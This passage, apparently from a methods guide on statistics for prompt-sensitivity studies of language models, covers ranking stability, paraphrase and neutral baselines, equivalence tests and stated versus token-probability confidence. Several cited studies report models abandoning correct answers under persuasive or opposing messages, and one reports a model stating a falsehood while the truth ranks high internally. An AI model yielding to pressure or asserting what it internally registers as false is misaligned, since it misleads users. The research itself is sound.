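The first wording leaves the same three models at the top but moves Claude Haiku 4.5 from sixth place to last. That change matters to someone who already uses Haiku, but not to someone choosing the best model. With the fourth wording, Claude Opus 4.8 drops from first to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves into first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro climbs from seventh to third.

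Zhan and colleagues calculated intervals for τ_b by repeatedly resampling the tasks. The interval runs from 0.27 to 0.65 for the fourth wording, and from 0.59 to 0.89 for the second, where the estimate is 0.84. The intervals extend much further below the estimates than above them, probably because resampling adds noise, which reverses pairs of models with similar scores. Noise probably also caused some of the reversals in the original data. The study ran the control wording twice, and average compliance hardly differed (49.5% and 49.2%). Comparing the model rankings from those two runs would show how many pairs reverse when the wording stays the same.

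Even a ranking that stays the same when the prompt is reworded can depend on how researchers score the answers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger rescored 20 systems that check for fabricated references, counting it as a false positive when a system flagged a real paper cited with an error such as the wrong venue. Sixteen of the 20 systems changed rank, and a different one came first. A ranking can also depend on which model judges the answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of such judges, tested 15 predicted orderings. Twelve held with the main judge, but only eight held with every judge.

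### The rank of one answer among the possible tokens

The last kind of rank concerns a single prompt and a single model. The rank of token t in the model's list of possible next tokens is

rank(t) = 1 + (number of tokens with a higher probability than t).

The most likely token has rank 1. A token's rank shows how many other tokens were more likely, but not by how much. For example, if "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and "no" rises from 0.05 to 0.15, "no" stays at rank 2 although its probability triples. Conversely, a token may climb from rank 400 to rank 40 while its probability stays negligible.

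Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used token ranks to look for correct answers that a model had not given. They tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, a small model trained on Italian and English, on 25 facts. For each fact, they wrote five prompts that introduced the same falsehood in different ways. One of the five presupposed the falsehood in a question, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly, and 18 of these errors were on the prompts with the presupposition.

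For each error, the researchers checked whether the correct name was nevertheless prominent inside the model. They didn't use the list from which the model picks its next token. Instead they used a lens, a method that converts a model's internal activity at an intermediate layer into a score for every token. If the correct name ranked high enough in this list, they classified the truth as "suppressed". The result depends on what counts as high enough:

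| Cut-off rank | Suppressed truths | Share of the 29 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 5 | 20 | 69% |
| 10 | 25 | 86% |
| 25 | 25 | 86% |

Davide and Collovà chose a cut-off of 10 and argue that their findings hold for any cut-off from 5 to 25. The count levels off at 10, but it rises by a quarter between 5 and 10. With a simpler lens and the same cut-off of 10, the count was 21 instead of 25, because four names that had ranked 8th or 9th fell to between 17th and 21st. A cut-off of 25 would have included them.

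A plateau isn't a good enough reason for choosing a cut-off, because false positives could also have levelled off. Minerva's vocabulary has 51,200 tokens, so a random token would almost never reach the top 10, but a wrong name of the right kind might often do so. For a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the lens's output in an early layer included the names of several competing painters. If wrong names reached the top 10 nearly as often as correct ones, the 25 cases would be very weak evidence. The study gives no false-positive rate, on the grounds that a lens produces a rank rather than a decision, but applying a cut-off turns the rank into a decision. The researchers could pair each correct name with a wrong one of the same kind that the prompt doesn't mention, and choose the cut-off on a separate set of facts so that few wrong names pass.

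An experiment on the model's internal activity provides better evidence. When the researchers removed the component associated with the false name, the model gave the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases, though three other answers got worse. Removing a random component of the same size never led to the correct answer. The correct answer was therefore available to the model in at least some of these cases.

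A researcher can avoid cut-offs by comparing the rank of the same token under the control and treated prompts. With enough items, a signed-rank test on the differences in rank shows whether the treatment tends to move the token up or down the list. The logarithm of the rank is a better starting point than the rank itself, because moving from 1 to 10 usually matters more than moving from 1,001 to 1,010.

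### Ties and lost magnitude

Models that grade or rate things may favour round numbers, which produces ties. If the grader rounded every mark to the nearest 5, two of the eight essays in the "raised" condition would show no change. The signed-rank test would drop them, and p would rise from 0.008 to 0.03. If it rounded to the nearest 10 (with halves rounded up), only essays B and F would change, and p would be 0.5. Ties can also make a rank correlation undefined. If a treatment led the grader to give every essay 70, it would destroy the ranking, but neither ρ nor τ_b could measure that.

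Rank-based tests also discard the size of an effect. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.008 for the "raised" condition, and would give the same value if every increase were ten times larger. Schaeffer and colleagues provide a real example. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, first with a plain prompt and then with five rewordings meant to produce more varied answers. For each rewording they used a one-sided sign test, which counts only how many topics became more varied. If chance alone decided, all 12 would do so with probability

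(1/2)¹² = 0.00024,

which is the smallest p-value that the test can produce with 12 topics. The study used three measures of variety at three scales. For variety within each model and in the pooled answers of all models, 25 of the 30 tests reached this minimum. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one of the three measures, the effective number of directions in which the pooled answers varied, it raised the average from 43.7 to 120.2. A rewording that raised every topic by 1% would have had the same p-value. A researcher who reports a rank-based test should therefore also report the median change and its interval.

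### Too few items

The smallest possible p-value also limits how many tests a study can run and still find a significant result. The simplest correction for multiple tests multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 12 topics and one-sided sign tests, a result in which every topic changes in the predicted direction is significant at the 5% level only if the study runs at most 204 tests. With eight essays, the limit is 12 one-sided tests or 6 two-sided tests. Running the same essays more times makes each mark more precise but doesn't raise this limit, because the test still uses only eight changes, one per essay.

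One exception also weakens the evidence more in a small set. If 11 of 12 topics improve, the sign test's one-sided p-value is 0.003, but if 9 improve it is 0.07. A treatment that helps on three quarters of topics could easily fail to reach significance. The signed-rank test does somewhat better when the exceptions are small, because they get low ranks.

### Very unequal items

A rank correlation can be high simply because the items differ widely. The "reordered" framing changes marks by 7.75 on average, yet ρ is 0.905, because the first run's marks range from 35 to 90 and changes of this size only swap essays that are next to each other in the ranking. If the eight essays had instead received 60, 61, 62 and so on up to 67 in the first run, the same eight changes would have reduced ρ to 0.12. Including a few very weak essays and a few very strong ones can therefore make almost any grading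 prompt look stable.

Models at the top and bottom of a ranking can raise the rank correlation even when the order of the models between them changes. Under both the plain prompt and rewording E of *AlienBench*, Ministral 3 14B came first and GPT-6 Luna came last. Without these two models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings falls from 0.66 to 0.33. People most need a ranking when choosing between models with similar scores, so a study should also report how often the order of close competitors reverses between the two prompts, and how often it reverses between two runs of the same prompt.

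## Telling an effect from ordinary variation

Flip rates and absolute changes need a baseline for comparison, and a repeat run is only one of three common kinds.

A repeat run of the same prompt shows how much outputs vary because of sampling and small numerical differences on the server. It doesn't show how much they vary with trivial edits, which can also change a model's answer. If a treatment changes the outputs more than a repeat run does, the edit had an effect, but the cause could be incidental wording.

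A paraphrase baseline measures how much the output changes when the control prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. That change includes the effect of different wording as well as sampling variation, so if a treatment changes the output more, it probably works through its meaning. The baseline doesn't account for added length or for accidental shifts in meaning in the paraphrase.

A neutral insertion adds an irrelevant sentence where the treatment would go. It suits treatments that add text, such as an injected plea for generosity, because both prompts then contain an interruption. But it is hard to find a sentence that really is irrelevant. Yang and colleagues began medical cases with "A family member came with me to the appointment", but one of their questions was whether the patient could manage at home, and a patient with a helpful relative might well manage better.

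### Why repeat runs aren't enough

Suppose a researcher changes "male" to "female" in a patient's description. This changes the patient's gender, but it also swaps in a word with different associations and typical contexts. The researcher could instead have swapped the pronouns or added a line stating the patient's gender. If the model responds differently to these versions, the measured effect of gender depends on which edit the researcher chose.

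In causal inference, treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. Yang and colleagues argue that prompt edits violate this assumption. A researcher can respond by defining the treatment more narrowly, by showing that many versions give the same result, or by estimating an average effect over versions. Yang and colleagues take a form of the last approach, testing whether the intended edit changes the output more than a harmless edit of similar size. Their results therefore apply to the particular wordings they used, and only indirectly to gender itself.

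The baseline paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the edit being tested, because larger paraphrases change more answers. When GPT-5.2 changed 5% of the tokens in each medical case, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about managing at home. When GPT-5.2 changed 60% of the tokens, Llama changed 14% of those answers. A gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens would look harmless next to a paraphrase that changes 20%, even if the model responded strongly to gender.

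### The procedure

The full comparison has five steps:

1. Measure the size of the treatment's edit, as the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced divided by the number in the original prompt.
2. Have another model paraphrase the original with an edit of the same size. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. If none succeeded, they kept the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target.
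3. Run the original, treated and paraphrased prompts, and measure how far each edited version moves the output from the original.
4. Test whether the treatment moves it further than the paraphrase does.
5. Correct for the number of tests.

For measures that have a value for every item, such as JSD and KL, step 4 is a paired t-test. If tᵢ is the change that the treatment causes on item i and bᵢ is the change in the baseline, the test uses the differences Dᵢ = tᵢ − bᵢ:

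t = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √n).

The test is one-sided because it checks whether the treatment causes more change than the baseline. The same test works for absolute changes in marks. In the "raised" condition, the eight essays' marks change by 3, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 5 and 1, and in the repeat run each changes by 1. The differences between the two sets of changes average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.31, so t is 4.3 and p is about 0.002. The effect of the plea for generosity is clearly larger than run-to-run variation.

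A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so the researchers use the bootstrap instead. In each of 1,000 resamples, they subtract the paraphrase's flip rate from the treatment's, and the p-value is the share of resamples in which the difference is zero or negative. They resample each case's three versions together to keep the comparison paired.

Step 5 is necessary because 20 independent tests of treatments that have no effect have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The correction described earlier, known as the Bonferroni correction, requires p < 0.0042 for each of 12 tests. This stricter threshold reduces power, so a one-sided test with 80% power at 0.05 has only 44% power at 0.0042.

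### Three benchmarks with a paraphrase baseline

From MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, Yang and colleagues kept 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter. On these questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the flip rates mentioned earlier, 14.9% for gender swaps and 14.1% for paraphrases. The gap is about seven questions and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), and neither is the difference in JSD.

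A 70-billion-parameter version responded more to gender, with 7.4% flips against 6.0% (p = 0.038) and a JSD of 0.041 against 0.032 (p = 0.016). Neither difference would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tests on MedQA. Still, the 14.9% and 14.1% are not proof that gender makes no difference, because the larger model's results in the same experiment suggest a small effect.

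The original MedPerturb study reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same 100 cases, three questions and two Llama 3.1 models as in their simulation. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added expressive language such as "really" and exclamation marks. Comparing each change with the paraphrase baseline on five metrics gave 120 tests. Five were significant after correction, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance.

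All five concern expressive language and the smaller model, so they are better evidence for one effect than for five. Expressive language flipped answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The baseline may have been slightly too easy to beat, since GPT-5.2 often couldn't find a paraphrase as extensive as the expressive edit. In one example, the edit made 222 token changes to a 58-token case, and the closest acceptable paraphrase made 142. But half of the paraphrases for expressive language reached at least 97% of their target, so the researchers doubt that the mismatch explains the effect.

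The gender edits produced no significant results, and 196 of their 200 paraphrases matched the size of the edit. In the example above, the gender swap and the paraphrase each changed one token, with the paraphrase turning a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one.

The researchers also compared the edits with repeat runs. For each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, they sampled ten answers to the original version of each case and ten to the edited version, and calculated the JSD between the two sets. They then shuffled the 20 answers between the versions 10,000 times to see how large the average JSD would be by chance. The JSD exceeded sampling noise in 14 combinations, but 12 of those were not significant when compared with paraphrases on any of the five metrics.

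A study that used only repeat runs would therefore have reported 14 effects, while the paraphrase baseline supports only two. Some of the difference could come from the tests. The comparison with repeat runs used sampled answers, while the one with paraphrases used token probabilities and a majority vote of three answers. It's also harder to show that an edit changes the output more than a paraphrase does than to show that it changes the output at all. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both points but don't estimate how much each contributed.

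When a repeat run is the baseline, whether a change is significant also depends on how noisy the model is. Swapping the gender changed both models' answers about managing at home by almost the same amount, a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of about 0.02. Only the larger model's change was significant, because its chance level of JSD was less than half the smaller model's.

DiscrimEval is a set of scenarios in which a model recommends yes or no on a decision about a person. Yang and colleagues used 70 of them to compare a white 60-year-old man with 14 alternatives that differed in gender, race or age. Some of the effects were large. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 in Llama 3.1 70B, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Yet none of the 14 effects differed significantly from the effect of paraphrasing in either model tested. The original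 audit found similar patterns in Claude 2.0, and the new results don't contradict it because they come from different models.

A paraphrase baseline has to be compared directly with the treatment, and one of the study's other analyses lacked this comparison. On Q-Pain, a set of questions about pain treatment, GPT-2 Large treated demographic groups differently in 5 of 28 comparisons. In four of those five, paraphrasing also had a significant effect. That casts some doubt on the racial differences, but one effect can be much larger than the other even when both are significant.

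### Positive and negative controls

A test that almost never finds an effect would also produce results like these. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, as described earlier. The swap flipped 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, which is 84 and 96 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline.

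As a negative control, one study repeated a question with the patient made one year older. The only significant result was KL for the smaller model (p = 0.046). Five metrics and two models make ten tests, and if these were independent, at least one would fall below 0.05 by chance 40% of the time.

The negative control is reassuring, but the positive control is too easy to be good evidence that the procedure can detect an effect of one or two percentage points. The professor and nurse biographies are a better check, because gender had a small effect there and the procedure still detected it.

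### When paraphrases set the bar too high

Any paraphrase of a medical case may change its meaning. If "fairly intense" suggests slightly more pain than "somewhat intense", a model that changes its advice may be responding correctly. Such changes enlarge the baseline, so a real treatment effect must be larger to reach significance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore describe their tests as conservative.

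Matching edits by the number of tokens they change isn't enough, because some words matter more than others. Replacing "he" with "she" and replacing "mild" with "moderate" both change one token, but a doctor would care far more about the second change. Researchers could ask people who haven't seen the model's answers whether each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, then repeat the analysis with only the paraphrases that do.

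A more serious problem is that a test of absolute change can miss a small effect in a constant direction. Suppose a paraphrase of the essay-grading prompt changes the eight marks by +4, −3, +2, −4, −2, +5, −3 and +1. The mean absolute change is 3, the same as in the "raised" condition, so the test shows no difference between the two, even though the paraphrase's changes cancel out and the plea for generosity in the "raised" condition increases every mark. A paired test on the signed changes gives an average difference of 3 marks and a one-sided p of about 0.035.

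However, the signed test needs more than one paraphrase. All eight essays share the same grading prompt, so testing a single rewording on them doesn't show how much the effects of rewordings vary. Another rewording might raise every mark by 3, just as one rewording of the *AlienBench* prompt raised all ten models' scores. If the treatment were no different from k harmless rewordings, it would have a 1/(k + 1) chance of raising the average mark the most. A researcher therefore needs at least 19 rewordings to reach p = 0.05 this way. The medical experiments avoid this problem because each case had its own paraphrase.

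The DiscrimEval analysis used only measures that ignore the direction of a change. In the larger model, describing the person as Black, Asian, Hispanic or Native American raised the log-odds of "yes" by between 0.69 and 1.00 on average, while changing the age to 20, 30, 40 or 50 moved them by at most 0.10. Such consistent differences between short edits would be surprising if the model were responding only to incidental wording. Yang and colleagues left out their signed regression because each contrast compares two categories and has no natural opposite. But a paired test could still compare the signed change for each contrast with that of its paraphrase. Until someone runs that test, a racial effect in this model remains quite possible.

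### Testing for the absence of an effect

When a treatment does not exceed the baseline, the result may be a false negative. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often treat such results as proof that there is no effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. But a study can show that the difference is too small to matter.

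An equivalence test starts with a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The researcher then tries to reject two hypotheses about the true average difference μ:

H₁: μ ≤ −δ

H₂: μ ≥ +δ.

If one-sided tests at the 5% level reject both the hypothesis that the difference is −δ or lower and the hypothesis that it is +δ or higher, the difference is probably between −δ and +δ. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. The test reverses the usual burden of proof, so a small or noisy study fails to show equivalence.

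Applied to the average marks of the eight essays, each compared with the first run, the test gives these results:

| Condition | Mean signed change | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 marks | Equivalent within 5 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 0 | −0.7 to +0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| "Raised" | +3 | +2.1 to +3.9 | No | Yes |
| "Reordered" | 0 | −5.9 to +5.9 | No | No |

The repeat run and the "reordered" condition have the same average change, but only the repeat run provides evidence of no effect. In the "raised" condition, the change is significantly different from zero and also equivalent to zero within 5 marks. These results are compatible because a change can be distinguishable from zero and still be smaller than 5 marks. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, describes effects of this kind as "simply too small to care about".

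Equivalence tests can require many items. If the true average change is zero, 80% power requires about

n = 8.6 × SD² / δ².

For the "reordered" condition, with a standard deviation of 8.7 marks and a margin of 2, the test requires about 165 essays. The framing would probably pass with that many, even though it changes the typical essay by nearly 8 marks. The test therefore has to use the measure that matters for the decision.

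The MedQA result for the smaller model shows what an equivalence test could add. The 90% interval for the extra flips caused by gender, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −1.4 to +3.0 percentage points. If the researchers had decided beforehand that anything under 5 points was negligible, they could have claimed equivalence with paraphrasing, but a 2-point margin would have been too narrow to support that claim.

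### Choosing the margin

The best basis for a margin, as for the gap between two grades, is how the result will be used. In studies of back pain, patients mark their pain on a 100 mm line, and researchers often treat 9 mm as the smallest difference that matters because patients report feeling slightly better after a change of that size.

Studies of language models often base the margin on the spread of the scores instead. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. Readers with a stricter standard can use the results for 3, but a pass at 7 adds nothing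 to a pass at 5, because any result that passes with a narrow margin also passes with a wider one.

A study that retests an earlier finding can base the margin on the earlier study's precision. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain stimulation experiment, set the margin at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For an ordinary two-sided test, that is about 1.5 times the original standard error. Even if a smaller effect exists, the original study was too small to provide convincing evidence for it.

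A margin chosen after seeing the data is much less useful, because any result counts as equivalent to zero if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would satisfy, and correctly calls these values exclusion bounds instead of claiming equivalence. In one comparison of a treatment with a placebo, the estimated effect is +0.21 standard deviations and the bound is 0.34. The data exclude an effect larger than the bound, but the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.37, which suggests that there is some effect.

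Poor record-keeping can also weaken an equivalence test. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found two conditions of a preference manipulation equivalent within 5 percentage points, based on only three runs. The study had 5,000 results per condition, but the researchers hadn't linked results for the same item across conditions, so they couldn't run a paired test. Their equivalence margin was also as large as the effect they were looking for. They call the result suggestive, which seems right.

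### Neutral sentences as a baseline

*Robust Is Salient* (Huynh, 2026) used both repeat runs and inserting a neutral sentence, and the two methods led to very different conclusions. Seven open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, had to help a listener identify a hidden pair of concepts by choosing one clue from a short list. The task and the neutral sentence came from *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which had adapted the task from a board game. Huynh added a framing in which a third person, who knows the answer, wants the listener to name a different pair. A second version of the framing also described that person's strategy.

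The program picked the model's highest-scoring option rather than sampling, so an unchanged prompt should always produce the same choice. Huynh checked this with 3,500 repeat runs and found no differences. Each framing changed every model's choice on between 30 and 77 of 108 items. An item counted as changed if the choice differed under either of two orders of the options.

But the neutral sentence, inserted at the same point in the prompt, changed between 14% and 37% of choices, depending on the model. Only 3 of the 14 combinations of model and framing clearly exceeded the neutral sentence's rate, by 11, 15 and 16 percentage points. For OLMo-2-7B, both framings changed fewer choices than the neutral sentence, though not significantly. Without sampling noise, comparing against a repeat run would have attributed all of these changes to the framing.

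The other 11 combinations are inconclusive, because Huynh estimates that the experiment can't reliably detect gaps below about 15 points. The framing that changed the most items, 77, exceeded the neutral sentence by 10 points, which wasn't significant. The three positive results may partly reflect the length of the framings, which were each three sentences long. If longer insertions cause more changes, as larger paraphrases do, a single neutral sentence underestimates how much change length alone would cause.

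Huynh also ran the framings on 142 items where having an opponent doesn't change which clue is best. The framings still changed the model's choice on 41 to 104 of these items. Huynh doesn't subtract this count from the main result because the two sets contain different kinds of items. Even so, it shows that many changes can occur when the best clue stays the same.

### The ratio of prompt variation to seed variation

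Another way to use repeat runs is to divide the variation between prompts by the variation between runs. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, did this for a tool in which a language model turns another model's written reasoning into a tree of steps. The tool then calculates six metrics from the tree, such as how often the reasoning checks earlier steps. To find out whether the wording of the tool's own prompt affected these metrics, they calculated

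prompt sensitivity = SD across three wordings / SD across three random seeds.

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run. The ratios ranged from 0.82 to 1.45 across six metrics and reasoning from two models. The researchers interpret values near 1 as a sign that wording matters no more than ordinary variation between runs.

That interpretation is too generous for the higher values. Runs with different wordings usually also differ through sampling, so a ratio of 1 is what we would expect if wording had no effect at all. If the two sources of variation are independent,

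ratio² = 1 + (SD from wording / SD from seeds)².

At a ratio of 1.45, wording alone would vary the metric about as much as sampling does.

The ratio is also hard to estimate from so few runs. If wording had no effect and each standard deviation came from three normally distributed values, 95% of ratios would fall between 0.16 and 6.2. The 12 published ratios are much closer together than that, perhaps because the researchers averaged over many reasoning traces before dividing. An interval for each ratio would show its precision.

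The ratio divides by run-to-run noise, so a noisier measurement makes any prompt look less influential. In Huynh's experiment, where repeat runs never differed, the ratio would be infinite even for the neutral sentence. Reporting the two standard deviations separately avoids this problem and lets readers compare the variation from wording with the smallest change that would matter to them.

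## Confidence as a treatment and as a measurement

Suppose a model has to say whether Quito lies north or south of the equator. It gives "south" a probability of 0.8 and, when a researcher asks how sure it is, writes "90%". Researchers can bring confidence into this experiment in four ways:

- They can tell the model to be confident ("Answer with certainty").
- They can tell it how accurate a source is ("An atlas that is right 70% of the time puts Quito in the north").
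- They can ask the model for its confidence and record the number it writes.
- They can read the probability that the model assigned to "south".

The instruction to be confident and the claim about the atlas are treatments, while the written number and the probability of "south" are measurements. A treatment can change one measurement without changing the other. A model told to be confident can write "100%" while the probability of "south" stays at 0.8. The claim about the atlas might lower that probability to 0.6, but the model would still usually answer "south" and might still write "90%".

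Some evidence suggests that models compute the two measurements differently. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) searched Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for the ten internal components that contributed most to a high stated confidence and the ten that contributed most to retrieving the answer. Only three components were on both lists. Neither measurement is the chance that the answer is right, since a model can give a common misconception a probability of 0.99.

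### Telling a model to be confident

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) compared prompts that began "You are a confident GPT" with prompts that began "You are a cautious GPT". The distribution of stated confidence was almost the same under both. Individual scores could still have changed, since comparing the distributions doesn't compare the two scores for each question.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* looked at individual samples. Its main models were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and one of its experiments added twelve confidence phrases to the prompt. The phrases affected most but not all samples. They had less effect in the system prompt than in the user's message, especially with GPT-3.5, so a phrase that seems to do nothing in the system prompt is worth testing in the user's message.

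An effect on most samples is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the same paper, adding random tokens to Llama-3-8B's system prompt changed its stated confidence on 58% of samples, but the average moved by only 0.3 percentage points. A fair test of a confidence phrase would therefore compare it with neutral text of the same length, and would report the signed change as well as the share of samples that changed.

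Both models are old. The closest evidence from recent models comes from Yang and Wang, whose scoring rule made some models reject far more impossible designs. But the rule combined a confidence threshold with a penalty for wrong answers, so we can't tell from the experiment what effect the wording about confidence would have had alone.

### Telling a model how accurate a source is

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied how models respond to advice. Their main model, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 two-choice questions about city latitudes. A second prompt then presented advice as coming from another language model and gave that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could pair any advice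 with any accuracy.

The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it or was neutral. Neutral advice still stated the other model's accuracy but had "xx" in place of its answer. The second prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". With the six accuracies, this made 36 versions of every question. The baseline was neutral advice with the first answer hidden. It gave Gemma no new information about the correct answer, so any changed answers came from sampling or the slightly different wording.

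The researchers measured how often the answer changed and how much probability Gemma gave to the option it had picked first, even if it later picked the other one. To calculate this probability, they first divided the logits (the raw scores a model turns into probabilities) by 3.3. The division makes confidence match accuracy more closely, but Gemma chose its answers using the undivided logits. If one option's logit is 3.3 higher than the other's, the reported confidence is 73%, yet the model picks that option 96% of the time. Two studies that both read confidence from token probabilities can therefore report very different numbers for the same output.

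These are the results, averaged over the six accuracies. The baseline rate of 12% follows from the published averages:

| First answer | Advice | Answers changed | Final confidence compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Neutral | about 12% | 0.00 |
| Hidden | Agrees | almost 0% | +0.05 |
| Hidden | Opposes | 85.0% | −0.30 |
| Shown | Neutral | 0% | +0.21 |
| Shown | Agrees | 0% | +0.09 |
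| Shown | Opposes | 39.2% | +0.09 |

The ideal in the last column comes from Bayes' rule. If the initial confidence is p and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, the confidence in the first option should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

For Quito, if the initial confidence in "south" is 0.8 and an atlas with 70% accuracy disagrees, the updated confidence is 0.63, so the answer should stay "south". In general, opposing advice should change the answer only if the advice's accuracy is higher than the initial confidence.

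Gemma changed its answers much more readily than that. When its first answer was hidden and the adviser's stated accuracy was 70%, it switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.96. Even at a stated accuracy of 50%, the threshold was 0.77. On a question with two options, advice that is right half the time provides no information, so Gemma must have been responding partly to the presence of an opposing answer. Higher stated accuracies made it switch more often, but a researcher who compared "a model with 90% accuracy disagrees" with no advice at all would attribute the whole effect to the stated accuracy. A better control is the same opposing advice with a stated accuracy of 50%.

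In the neutral condition with the first answer shown, the flip rate hides an effect on confidence. No answers changed between the first and second prompts, so exact match was 100%, but Gemma's confidence was 0.21 above the ideal because the prompt included its first answer. The flip rate of zero is also an effect, since about 12% of answers changed in the baseline. In the last row, confidence looks nearly right only because two errors offset each other. Including Gemma's own answer made it too confident, and opposing advice lowered its confidence too much.

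Showing the first answer had this effect only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, Gemma changed 33.2% of answers with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden. Simple copying doesn't explain the result, because when asked which of two numbers was even, Gemma changed 8.8% of its own answers, all of them correct, but 74.5% of the wrong answers that researchers substituted for them. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice, so its results don't measure how much stated accuracy matters.

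### Asking a model for its confidence

Researchers usually ask "How confident are you that your answer is correct?" after the model has answered, when it can see its answer. If other models behave like Gemma, asking the question raises the confidence it is supposed to measure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) separates a model's confidence in an answer from its commitment to that answer by asking about the same answer twice, once as the model's own and once as part of the user's message. A researcher can use the second version to check whether a treatment changed the confidence or only the commitment.

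The wording of the question also matters. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B answer factual questions and then rate its confidence from 0 to 99. For questions the model had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with the correct one and measured how this changed its preference for high ratings. They computed this preference as the average logit of six high ratings (from 70 to 99) minus the average logit of six low ones (from 0 to 30).

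The replacement lowered this measure by 7.07 with the original wording, by 10.63 with "How certain are you that it is correct?", by 3.35 with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?", and by 3.75 with a fourth wording. The effect varied by a factor of about three between questions that mean nearly the same thing. The mechanism varied less, as each new wording shared six to eight of its ten most important internal components with the original. The figures are in logits, so they don't translate directly into percentage points of stated confidence, and they come from one small model and one dataset.

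The researchers were looking for the source of overconfidence, so they selected cases where putting in the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. When they compared this with other answers, the correct answer lowered the confidence measure by 8.50, a different wrong answer by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.68. In these cases, stated confidence depended on whether the answer was the one the model had originally given, and hardly at all on whether it was right.

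Changing the format of the question can matter even more. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence on a set of yes-or-no questions averaged 43.2% when the prompt asked directly for an answer and a score, and 92.4% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning first. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the phrasing of the reasoning influenced confidence more than the accuracy of the reasoning did. In one model, confidence tended to be higher when the reasoning contained "maybe" or "perhaps" and lower when it contained "double check". A treatment that leads a model to check its work more often might therefore lower its confidence without making its answers worse.

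### When asking changes the answers

A researcher who tells a model to be less sure of itself may want to use its stated confidence as a manipulation check. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, provide evidence that asking for confidence can interfere with the outcome. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, they checked whether the model's answer had changed by asking a separate question, which they left out of the conversation history. They then repeated the experiment, this time also asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer.

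Asking for confidence lowered average resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. That count is weak evidence that the question generally makes models easier to persuade. If each combination were equally likely to go either way, 12 or more would show a decrease about 12% of the time, and results from the same model aren't independent. The sizes of the changes show more clearly that the question had an effect, but its direction depended on the model and the topic. Without any extra persuasion tactics, Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, while Mistral 7B's resistance on general facts rose by 36.3 percentage points.

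Some of the increases may come from how the researchers defined resistance, which was 100% minus the share of all questions on which the model went from right to wrong. A model that first answers 60% of the questions correctly can't score below 40%, even if it then switches to a wrong answer every time. If asking for confidence lowers a model's initial accuracy, its resistance can seem to improve. This is plausible because when the researchers later trained the models to resist persuasion, five of the six had lower initial accuracy in the version with confidence scores. Counting only the questions the model first answered correctly would solve the problem.

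The experiment also lacks a condition that asks for some other number, such as how familiar the topic is, so the effect could come from having any additional task. Either way, including the confidence question in both the treated and control conversations can still bias the estimated effect. If the question makes a model easier to persuade, it will change the treated conversations more than the control ones, and the estimate will be too large. Asking it in a separate conversation avoids this.

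Stated confidence still contained useful information. When a model changed its answer, its confidence had started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fallen from round to round before the change. The models in this study were all much less capable than the leading systems of 2026, which may respond differently to the same question.

### Scores of 90, 95 and 100

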